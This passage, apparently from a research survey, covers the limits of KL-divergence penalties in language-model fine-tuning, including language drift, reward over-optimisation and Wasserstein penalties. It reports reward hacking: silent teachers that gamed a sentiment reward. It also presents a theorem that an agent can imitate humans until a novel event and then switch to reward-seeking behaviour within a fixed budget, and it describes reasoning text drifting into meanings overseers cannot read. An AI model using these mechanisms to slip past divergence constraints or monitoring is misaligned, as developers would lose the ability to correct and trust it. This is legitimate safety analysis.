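Without the penalty, the speaker wrote strings like "it is camping camping camping". The penalty prevented almost all of this collapse, and a typical message became "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English with the wrong preposition.

People understood the penalised speaker nine percentage points less often than they understood the original captioner. With about 400 guesses per speaker, that gap is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two figures come from separate sessions, though, which may account for some of the difference.

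The messages became less useful to a person choosing between two pictures, and the automatic scores do not explain why. Relative to the original captioner, the fluency score fell by 3.12 and the image-conditioned score by 3.06. An awkward sentence lowers both, so subtracting the fluency score from the image-conditioned score gives a rough measure of how closely a message fits its picture. That measure barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.97, and word overlap with human captions fell only from 73% to 70%. The messages apparently still described their pictures about as well as before.

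A small divergence can also make a model easier to understand. Another speaker drew 20 captions from the frozen captioner and learned to choose among them, using a model of how a listener would respond. People chose correctly 86% of the time with this speaker. Choosing one of 20 samples produces a divergence of at most ln 20, or about 3 nats. The size of a divergence therefore does not determine whether people will understand the model better or worse.

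### True captions that mainly the trained listener understood

Lazaridou and colleagues then eliminated structural and semantic drift by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. They let training change progressively more of the two networks.

| Parts that training could change | Trained listener correct | Humans correct |
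|---|---|---|
| The component that chooses captions | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% |

The trained listener improved at each step while people got worse. In one round, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that, for these two networks, the sentence had come to mean something more specific, such as "Mike has a yellow hat", or even that the target picture was darker.

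The effect was modest, since the human decline was only four points. But it shows that no penalty on the speaker's text can fully preserve meaning, because training the listener can change what a text means. If a reference speaker chose evenly among five captions, always choosing the same one would add only ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, to the penalty.

### When both partners learn

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) explains how this happens in a very simple game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the executor pushes red for a triangle and blue for a square.

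Let a be the probability that the instructor sends the correct message, minus one half, and let b be the probability that the executor obeys the literal message, minus one half. Training changes each in proportion to the other:

da/dt = b and db/dt = a

The sum a + b therefore grows exponentially in whichever direction it starts. Suppose the executor initially obeys 70% of messages, but the instructor sends the correct one only 20% of the time. Then a is −0.3 and b is 0.2. Their sum is negative, so training drives both probabilities to zero. As a result, "push red" reliably means "push blue", and the pair earns the full reward.

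If triangles and squares are equally common, the instructor sends each message half the time throughout, so a fluency score would not change. Divergence from a reference model that is given the shape would be only 0.22 nats, as the instructor's rate of wrong messages rises from 80% to 100%. Most of the change in meaning takes place in the executor, which a penalty on the messages does not cover.

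Jacob and colleagues prove that a second game with the button colours swapped prevents the reversal if both games share one executor and that executor initially obeys more than half the time. The two instructors' initial errors then cancel out in the executor's training. They also studied a strategy game in which the instructor could choose only from 500 common instructions written by people. Meanings drifted there too, and training on several variants of the game reduced the drift.

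Freezing the listener is a more direct remedy. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained the penalised speaker with a frozen listener, human success rose from 69% to 75%, still below the original captioner's 78%. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) likewise describes a fixed listener as largely preventing semantic drift, because it keeps communication tied to the original data. It also notes that the method is similar to preference tuning. Developers usually freeze the reward model during training, so it cannot develop a private code with the model it scores.

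However, a speaker can exploit a frozen listener's mistakes. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, trained speakers to describe coloured shapes to a frozen listener. With a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens, that listener chose correctly 98% of the time, but new listeners did so only about 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the speaker's tokens came from the normal vocabulary of shapes and colours. This happened because the frozen listener interpreted unfamiliar strings with great confidence. Averaging over up to 30 separately trained listeners made the messages much easier for new listeners to understand.

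These speakers had no penalty toward a reference model, which would have made such improbable strings expensive.

### Changed word use in current models

The early experiments used networks with a few hundred hidden units and vocabularies far smaller than a modern model's. We can infer little about current systems from the size of their effects, but the conditions behind the drift still occur. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and then reads them to produce an answer, so the same network is both speaker and listener. If training rewards only the answer, the way the model writes those steps and the way it reads them can change together.

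Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, looked for drift under such a reward. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school-level mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning on the final answer or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. For reinforcement learning they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally omits the penalty toward a reference model.

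In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and correctly answered that the grooming cost $70. The quoted sentence is fluent, but "the cost of the dog" now means the price of grooming it. This is a single example from a small model, and careless writing could also explain it.

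To measure the effect more broadly, Sullivan and Koller gave other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to predict the final answer. These models did worse with reasoning that the Llama and Gemma models produced after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Copies of the same model from other training runs also did worse, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. Qwen showed almost no such drift. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

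The comparison favours supervised fine-tuning, which directly teaches a model to imitate clearly written solutions. Still, the difference between Qwen and the other two fits the researchers' explanation that models drift when they have to discover new behaviour.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They define drift as the forward KL from human language to the model, measured over both reasoning and answers. The best-scoring model never gives a wrong answer that a person might give, so its forward KL is infinite even if its reasoning stays in plain English. The theorem therefore does not show that a useful penalty on the reasoning text must greatly reduce performance.

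More extreme cases exist in larger models. A comment on the online essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter suspects language drift, arguing that nothing in training gave the model a reason to keep its wording normal. That is plausible, but the string alone isn't enough to tell whether the words had acquired new meanings.

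Words can also become more common without changing their meaning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. Use of the word also rose on prompts that did not ask for that personality, where the reward did not apply. Counting unusual words would detect this harmless habit but not the change of meaning in "the cost of the dog".

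The clearest recent measurement of a change in a word's meaning is for "some". People often take "some students passed" to imply that not all did, although it is literally true if all of them did. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how often models adopt the "not all" reading at different stages of training. In Tülu-3 models, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during preference tuning with DPO and stayed there after later reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3, it fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning texts, but reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied to the same base model, left it almost unchanged at 78.2%.

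Reinforcement learning was therefore not the cause in either family. The Tülu-3 result is the most relevant to penalties, because DPO includes a reference model and the model's usual reading of "some" still changed. Both readings of "some" are valid, and the result concerns how a model interprets text rather than how it writes. But after the tuning, the model would more often misunderstand a user who writes "some" to mean "not all".

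## A chatbot trained within a fixed divergence budget

Cohen and colleagues trained a chatbot under a hard cap on the total divergence of each conversation, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. The chatbot used most of this budget in its first few turns to switch to a different kind of behaviour, and the cap hardly restrained it afterwards.

### The teacher, the student and the reward

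The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which predicts text but has not been trained as an assistant. It generated a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher's lines. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that score was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

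Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose an imperfect reward. Students often sound happy when a teacher has helped them, but we don't want a teacher to pursue cheerful replies above all else.

They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning. Other researchers have had more success. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that in well-tuned runs with a KL constraint, the divergence grows at first and then rises only slowly. The budget that works varies with model size.

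Cohen and colleagues then built the limit into the agent. Its trainable part was a single layer that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and produced changes to the next-token probabilities. An extra output of this layer set the fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The program mixed the changed probabilities with Mixtral's own so that the result diverged from Mixtral's by that amount, then deducted the log-ratio of the chosen token from the budget.

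Four agents had a budget of 10 nats per conversation and three had 20. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

### A budget spent on silence

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, or 0.5. Silence earned more total reward because silent exchanges are short. For example, if a silent exchange takes 10 tokens and a friendly one 50, a 256-token conversation has room for 25 silent exchanges, worth 12.5 points in total, but only five friendly ones, worth at most 5.

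Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, which Mixtral would rarely have written. After several blank turns, Mixtral assigned a high probability to another, so further empty replies added almost no divergence. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges and again added divergence essentially only once.

The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to change the spacing, and they could not guarantee silence. They still used almost all of their budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

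GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the first agent named, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the reference model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the reference model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

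A judge's preference for a conversation over a series of blank lines is unsurprising. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they show that a teacher can stop responding to a student altogether within a budget of 20 nats. That budget was fairly strict by earlier standards, since Ziegler and colleagues had allowed 10 nats for continuations of only 24 tokens.

The teacher's silence is a change in how the model tends to respond, which is the broader of the two senses of meaning for a model's text. It is not a case of familiar wording with a new meaning, because a silent teacher keeps neither the original wording nor the original meaning.

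### Why the average per token misleads

Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. The share of empty teacher replies rose for the 20-nat agents and stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents, even though the longer conversations halved the average divergence allowed per token.

Suppose switching to a new pattern adds a one-time divergence of c, and each token after that adds a small divergence of e. Over n tokens, the total is about c + e·n and the average is c/n + e. As the conversation gets longer, the average falls towards e while the share of the conversation that follows the new pattern rises towards 100%. A switch that adds 20 nats contributes an average of 0.078 nats per token over 256 tokens, 0.039 over 512 and 0.002 over 10,000.

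A cap on the average divergence per token would therefore allow more such switches the longer the agent writes. At 0.039 nats per token, the agent could make nineteen of them in 10,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

But a cap on total divergence can allow harmful changes and rule out harmless ones. A cap of 20 nats would let the model stay silent, yet it would rule out a mild change of style that adds 0.05 nats per token once the text passes 400 tokens.

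### Earlier and later work on over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured how training against an imperfect reward goes wrong. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and then trained a language model against a proxy. As the language model's divergence from its starting point grew, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell, an effect they call over-optimisation.

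With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

choosing the best of n samples: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β (here not the penalty strength) describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the scores up to 10 nats.

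Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty made the model stop diverging sooner, much as ending the training early would. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also warn that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small divergence budget, as the silent teachers later did.

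Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gains shrink with each round.

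The safe size of the budget depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a simplified setting, the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the divergence budget. A budget much larger than log M adds no benefit and makes it easier for the chatbot to exploit the reward model's errors. By this rule, the budget should be about 12.6 nats for the 300,000 comparisons in their largest test, and a budget of 20 nats would need nearly 500 million comparisons.

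These figures are rough because the theory treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw. In experiments with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the predicted curve fitted the effect of more data well, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

### The reference model is not the people it imitates

Cohen and colleagues argue that the silent teachers moved further from human behaviour than their budget suggests. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn a behaviour that the reference model shows in one conversation out of 22,000 into standard behaviour. They doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the 10-nat agents were within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned to predict.

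This is a judgement of plausibility, not a measurement. Web text may well contain worksheets with blank lines for pupils to fill in a dialogue.

The general point holds regardless, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, if A and B are both close to C, they are fairly close to each other. Suppose that trusted people never take some action, while the reference model and the tuned model both take it 0.5% of the time. The tuned model's divergence from the reference is zero, and the people's is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. But the tuned model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it gives some probability to an action they never take.

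A penalty or cap keeps the first of these quantities small, and training on human text keeps the second small. Neither limits the third, which is the one that matters for safety.

### A theorem about new situations

Theorem 1 in Cohen and colleagues' paper extends this argument to an ideal imitator, ξ, which predicts by Solomonoff induction. The imitator combines the predictions of every possible computer program and gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so it favours simple explanations. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what trusted people do.

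Let U be the agent's goal, expressed as a score for whole histories, and let h be the history so far. Let E be an event that has just occurred for the first time, and let v be any score below the best one achievable. K(·) stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The theorem guarantees that some policy π achieves an expected score above v with a divergence, in bits, of

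KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

One bit is about 0.69 nats. This bound follows from the proof and is slightly tighter than the published one. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure and for Bayes' rule. The third term is there because the search needs a test for when a policy is good enough, and a convenient choice of v can keep this term small.

The proof works by adding a switch to each program in the mixture:

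1. Take any program that predicts what people do, and change it so that it predicts the same actions until E happens and the near-optimal policy π afterwards.
2. The change adds at most Δ bits of code, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound. The new program's initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Before E, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of human data can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights is the same when E arrives.
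4. Across all programs, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight then predicts π. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it.
5. The log-ratio between π and ξ is therefore at most Δ bits for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

The bound does not depend on how long the agent acts after the switch or on how well the trusted people behaved. As with the silent teachers, the switch adds to the divergence only once. The agent can also imitate people faithfully until a suitable event occurs and save its budget for then.

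More training data helps only by leaving fewer events that have never happened, and it helps very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, reaching step one billion is a new event with a very short description, even after hundreds of millions of earlier steps.

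### Other measures of distance

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make the problem worse. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on this distance, an agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. Moving one percentage point of probability adds the same amount to the distance whether it goes to a common action or to one that people never take, so the agent moves it to the actions with the highest reward. KL divergence, by contrast, becomes infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the reference model never takes.

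A stricter measure of divergence may work better. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. They replace it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio of the two models' probabilities instead of its logarithm. If a model always gives a response that the reference model gives once in 22,000 times, its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. Their method changes one line of DPO and, under their assumptions, provably limits over-optimisation.

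*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also favours chi-squared, and recommends penalising unusual situations instead of unusual actions. Penalising situations gave better results on the true objective in every environment tested. Late in a silent conversation, for example, one more blank is an ordinary next token, but Mixtral would rarely produce the conversation as a whole. In a chatbot, though, the situation is the text so far, and a divergence summed over the whole conversation already includes the divergence accumulated in reaching that text.

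Kwa and colleagues doubt that a cap on KL helps if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In their toy model, an agent that has reached the cap can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and its ordinary answers worse. They expect, but do not prove, that true quality will end up near the reference model's level. This mechanism can't explain the silent teachers, whose reward never exceeded 1 per reply.

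### Objections

Developers usually start preference tuning from a model that has already learned to answer questions. Such a model would probably give a blank reply a much lower probability than raw Mixtral does, so 20 nats might not be enough to produce silence. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to commercial assistants. But a better starting point does not remove the problem, because Gao and colleagues still found over-optimisation when they started from models fine-tuned to imitate human demonstrations.

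The reward was also crude. A developer could have removed the incentive for silence by scoring empty replies zero, and a real student would not keep answering a silent teacher with silence. The experiment is evidence about what a cap permits when the reward is wrong, but it gives no estimate of how often rewards are wrong in this way.

The theorem is harder to apply in practice. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the proof shows only that a near-optimal policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it. The experiment's budget of 20 nats is also too small for the theorem's argument. It equals about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary program code, and a program for searching over policies would need far more. The theorem mainly shows that the necessary budget stays fixed as the agent's lifetime grows.

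Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were too weak to test the whole argument. The theory assumes that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple. Silence probably earned the highest reward available, but its optimality was not what made it simple. The experiment does support the claim that an optimiser can reach simple, non-human behaviour while diverging little from an imitator.

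### Imitators that ask for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious reference model. Instead of averaging over all explanations of human behaviour, it keeps a set of plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives:

ν(action | h) = minimum of μ′(action | h) over all plausible models μ′

If three equally plausible models assign probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero to an action, their Bayesian average is 0.7% but their minimum is zero. The minimums for all possible actions usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help.

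A suitable setting makes it very likely that the plausible set contains μ, the true model of the trusted people. When it does, ν never gives an action more probability than μ does, so KL(π ‖ ν) is at least as large as KL(π ‖ μ). Any agent within budget relative to ν is therefore also within budget relative to the people. This argument doesn't need the triangle inequality, which KL divergence doesn't satisfy.

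Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a reference for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because every model in it might leave out the same possibility.

In a follow-up that drops the penalty, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes a very large negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it believes a novel scheme could gain it little but lose it a lot. When its expected reward falls too low, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor and that only a mentor can trigger a simple event that has never happened before. The agent is again an idealised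 Bayesian, so the result applies no more directly to current language models than Theorem 1 does.

Online replies to Cohen and colleagues raised a different concern, that staying close to human behaviour prevents an AI from doing useful things that people cannot do. One reader argued that curing malaria might require steps that no person would think of taking. Cohen and colleagues concede this and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

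The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is more hopeful about existing methods, arguing that training which changes a model's action probabilities as little as possible should make bizarre solutions less likely. A commenter replied that the penalty mainly constrains sentences and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. The silent teachers are some evidence for this reply, since a limit on divergence did not protect the purpose of the conversation.

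Another reader of Cohen and colleagues suggested checking that text looks normal at every scale, from single tokens to a short summary of the whole. Near the end of a silent conversation, each blank message is easy to predict, but a summary of the conversation would describe a teacher who ignores a student. The reader added that someone would have to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability.

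## A penalty that counts synonyms as close

KL divergence does not distinguish a synonym from an unrelated word, so Na and colleagues replaced it with a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which is smaller when probability moves between similar tokens. Models trained with this penalty wrote better summaries and chatbot answers. But token similarity is a poor guide to stance, because words with opposite meanings often count as similar.

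### The cheapest way to move probability

Suppose a reference model looks at a picture of a small cat and answers "cat" 90% of the time, "kitten" 5% and "table" 5%. One tuned model swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". Both have a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.85 · ln 18, or about 2.46 nats, although only the second usually gives a wrong answer.

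The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between tokens:

W(π, ρ) = min over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of tokens

Here Pᵢⱼ is the amount of probability moved from token j in the reference model to token i in the tuned model, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two tokens. Summing Pᵢⱼ over i must give the reference model's probability for token j, and summing over j must give the tuned model's probability for token i. If "cat" and "kitten" are 0.2 apart and "table" is 1 away from both, the penalty is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 for the first swap and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for the second.

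Na and colleagues take the distances from the frozen reference model. Its embedding table stores a vector for each token, and Cᵢⱼ is the straight-line distance between the vectors for tokens i and j.

This measure would be proportional to total variation distance if every pair of different tokens were equally far apart, and it shares the weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in that distance. The penalty for moving one percentage point of probability from "cat" to a neighbouring token is the same whether the reference model gave that neighbour a probability of one in 20 or one in a billion.

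### From a distance to a penalty on each token

Finding the cheapest plan exactly, over a whole vocabulary and at every position, would be too slow. Na and colleagues therefore add a term that favours spread-out plans:

min over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ − H(P)/λ

H(P) is the entropy of the plan. The larger λ is, the closer the result comes to the exact distance, and they use λ = 100. The best plan now has a simple form, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−λCᵢⱼ):

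Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ · Kᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Only the positive numbers u and v remain unknown, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by repeated rescaling:

1. Set every u and v to one.
2. Set each uᵢ to πᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ, which makes the plan match the tuned model's probabilities.
3. Set each vⱼ to ρⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼuᵢ, which makes it match the reference model's probabilities but slightly upsets the first match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

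The penalty for writing token i is then

φᵢ = (1/λ) · log uᵢ = (1/λ) · log [ πᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ ]

(The minus sign before the logarithm in the paper contradicts the paper's own definition of u.) Training subtracts β · φᵢ from the reward at each token, just as it would subtract β · log(πᵢ/ρᵢ) under a KL penalty. In the denominator, a KL penalty uses the reference probability of one token, while φᵢ uses a sum that includes contributions from all the token's neighbours. A word that the reference model would rarely write can therefore have a small penalty if a close neighbour was likely.

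To save time, Na and colleagues keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and each model's 128 most probable tokens. Training took 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty, and peak memory use rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

### Better answers, but no test of values

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users in dialogue. For each kind of penalty, they tried eight strengths and reported the best model. A version of GPT-4 then chose between paired responses in five rounds of 50 pairs. The table gives each model's share of wins against the model trained with the usual reverse KL penalty.

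| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.608 | 0.616 |
| Chi-squared | 0.540 | 0.344 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 |
| Forward KL | 0.040 | 0.564 |

With 250 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.03, so the Wasserstein results are unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage was smaller elsewhere, at 0.560 for a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and 0.532 for Gemma-7B. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the Wasserstein model scored 4.27 and the reverse KL model scored 4.00. But another divergence, which ignores similarity between tokens, reached 4.26, so the gain on that test may have little to do with synonyms.

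During training on summaries, the KL and Wasserstein penalties mostly rose and fell together (correlation 0.917), though the Wasserstein penalty tended to be more lenient. A uniformly weaker KL penalty would probably not have done as well as the Wasserstein penalty, because Na and colleagues had tuned the KL penalty's strength too.

None of these results show that the model's values stayed closer to the reference model's. The judge rated summaries on relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and dialogue on helpfulness. A model can do well on all of these even if its stances change. The Wasserstein model's summaries also beat the reference model's in 92% of comparisons, which shows that training improved the summaries but not that it preserved anything in them.

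An example in the appendix shows how the judge can miss a small change of wording. In a Reddit post, a driver gets revenge on a tailgater by stopping just past an apartment gate, so that "the gate lowered blocking him out". The KL model's summary invented a minor collision. The Wasserstein model's summary was more accurate and won, but it said "Gate raised up blocking him out". A measure of token similarity may treat replacing "lowered" with "raised" as a minor change, though one example cannot show that the penalty caused the mistake.

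### Comparing the penalties with BERTScore

Na and colleagues also tested whether a low penalty goes with similar meaning. They measured text similarity with BERTScore, which *BERTScore* (2019) introduced for evaluating generated text. It represents each token by a vector that depends on the surrounding words, matches it with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities. The table gives the correlation between BERTScore and the negative of each penalty, for responses from the tuned and reference models.

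| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1734 | 0.0172 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2160 | 0.1749 |

The Wasserstein penalty correlated more strongly with BERTScore than the KL penalty did on both tasks, and on dialogue the KL penalty was almost unrelated to it. But even the Wasserstein penalty accounts for less than 5% of the variation in BERTScore (the squared correlation), so the size of the penalty is a poor guide to how similar two responses are.

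BERTScore is a weak test of whether a stance has changed. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) changed words in translations so that they expressed the opposite sentiment. Translations with one such error still had an average BERTScore of 0.85. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier studies in which negating a sentence also left scores high. A penalty could therefore agree perfectly with BERTScore and still let a model reverse its position.

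### Neighbours with opposite meanings

The Wasserstein penalty assumes that tokens with nearby embeddings mean similar things. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of distance when choosing tokens, states more loosely that tokens with similar semantic or syntactic roles tend to be close. "Yes" and "no" could therefore be close despite their opposite meanings, because they play very similar roles.

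Opposites are often close together in embedding space because they occur in the same contexts. As *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) explains, "hot" and "cold" both concern temperature and differ only in direction along that scale. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared pairs of synonyms and antonyms in several models. In Pythia, overall similarity separated the two groups modestly at the embedding layer and not at all in later layers. Yet probes could identify antonyms even in small models, and almost perfectly in Llama. The models represent the difference between a synonym and an opposite, but plain distance doesn't capture it. A distance based on the directions that the probes use might work better.

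With the present distance, the penalty could make it easier to reverse a stance. KL penalizes replacing "yes" with "no" as much as replacing it with an equally improbable "table". If "yes" and "no" are as close as "cat" and "kitten" in the earlier example, the distance-based penalty for "no" is only a fifth of the penalty for "table".

The mathematical guarantee also becomes weaker. Let c be the distance between the closest pair of tokens, and D the expected sum of exact Wasserstein distances over a response. No probability can shift by more than D/c, because moving any amount of probability adds at least c times that amount to the distance. With c = 0.2, D = 0.1 would allow a shift of 50 percentage points. Bringing synonyms closer lowers c, which loosens the limit on every other change as well.

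### How preferring "No" can make "Yes" more likely

Similarity between tokens causes a different problem in DPO. The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens, even if both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. The lost probability must go to other responses, some of which may have the opposite meaning.

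They first trained models to answer in one word whether they agreed with a statement. In each run they applied DPO to a single prompt, with a penalty strength of 0.1. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average.

The reversal did not last. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens that had gained the most probability in any run. Most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are different tokens from the original "No". Stopping training early could therefore leave a model that gives the wrong answer, though with more training it would give the right answer in an unusual spelling.

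The explanation lies in how a model scores its next token. It represents the text so far as a vector h and multiplies it by a vector W_z for each possible token z. To widen the gap between the preferred token y⁺ and the other token y⁻, training moves h in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any third token z,

d/dt log π(z | x) = a · [ W_z · (W_y⁺ − W_y⁻) + c ]

where a is positive and c (here not a distance) is the same for every such token. Subtracting the vectors of two similar words removes much of what they share, which for "No" and "Never" includes their negative meaning. The remaining direction may point towards "Yes".

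An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. The first coordinate measures agreement and the second measures how plain the word is:

- "No" is (−1, 1).
- "Never" is (−1.5, −1).
- "Yes" is (1, 1).

The training direction is (0.5, 2). Moving one unit in that direction raises the score of "No" by 1.5 and "Yes" by 2.5, and lowers the score of "Never" by 2.75. If the model starts with 85% "No", 14% "Yes" and 1% "Never", moving two units leaves it with 45% "No" and 55% "Yes". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as DPO is meant to do, but the model now agrees with the statement more often than not.

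This example ignores changes to the token vectors, which push the preferred token's probability back up. Razin and colleagues prove that if h stayed fixed, the preferred token could never lose probability in this one-token setting. In all three real models, the part of the training direction perpendicular to the preferred token's vector was longer than the part along it. The difference was greatest for "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, where the perpendicular part had a length of 3.14 and the part along the vector 0.16. For the same words in OLMo-1B, the lengths were 2.26 and 1.62.

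DPO's reference model doesn't prevent this, because the loss compares the tuned model with it only on the two responses in each pair, and neither response contains "Yes". A separate KL penalty on text the tuned model generates would add about 0.47 nats for the change in the example. So likelihood displacement is evidence against relying on DPO's reference model, but not against KL penalties in general.

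### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested DPO on longer answers. They took about 370 unsafe prompts from the test set SORRY-Bench and sampled two responses to each from the model they would train. A refusal ranked above an answer that complied, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another.

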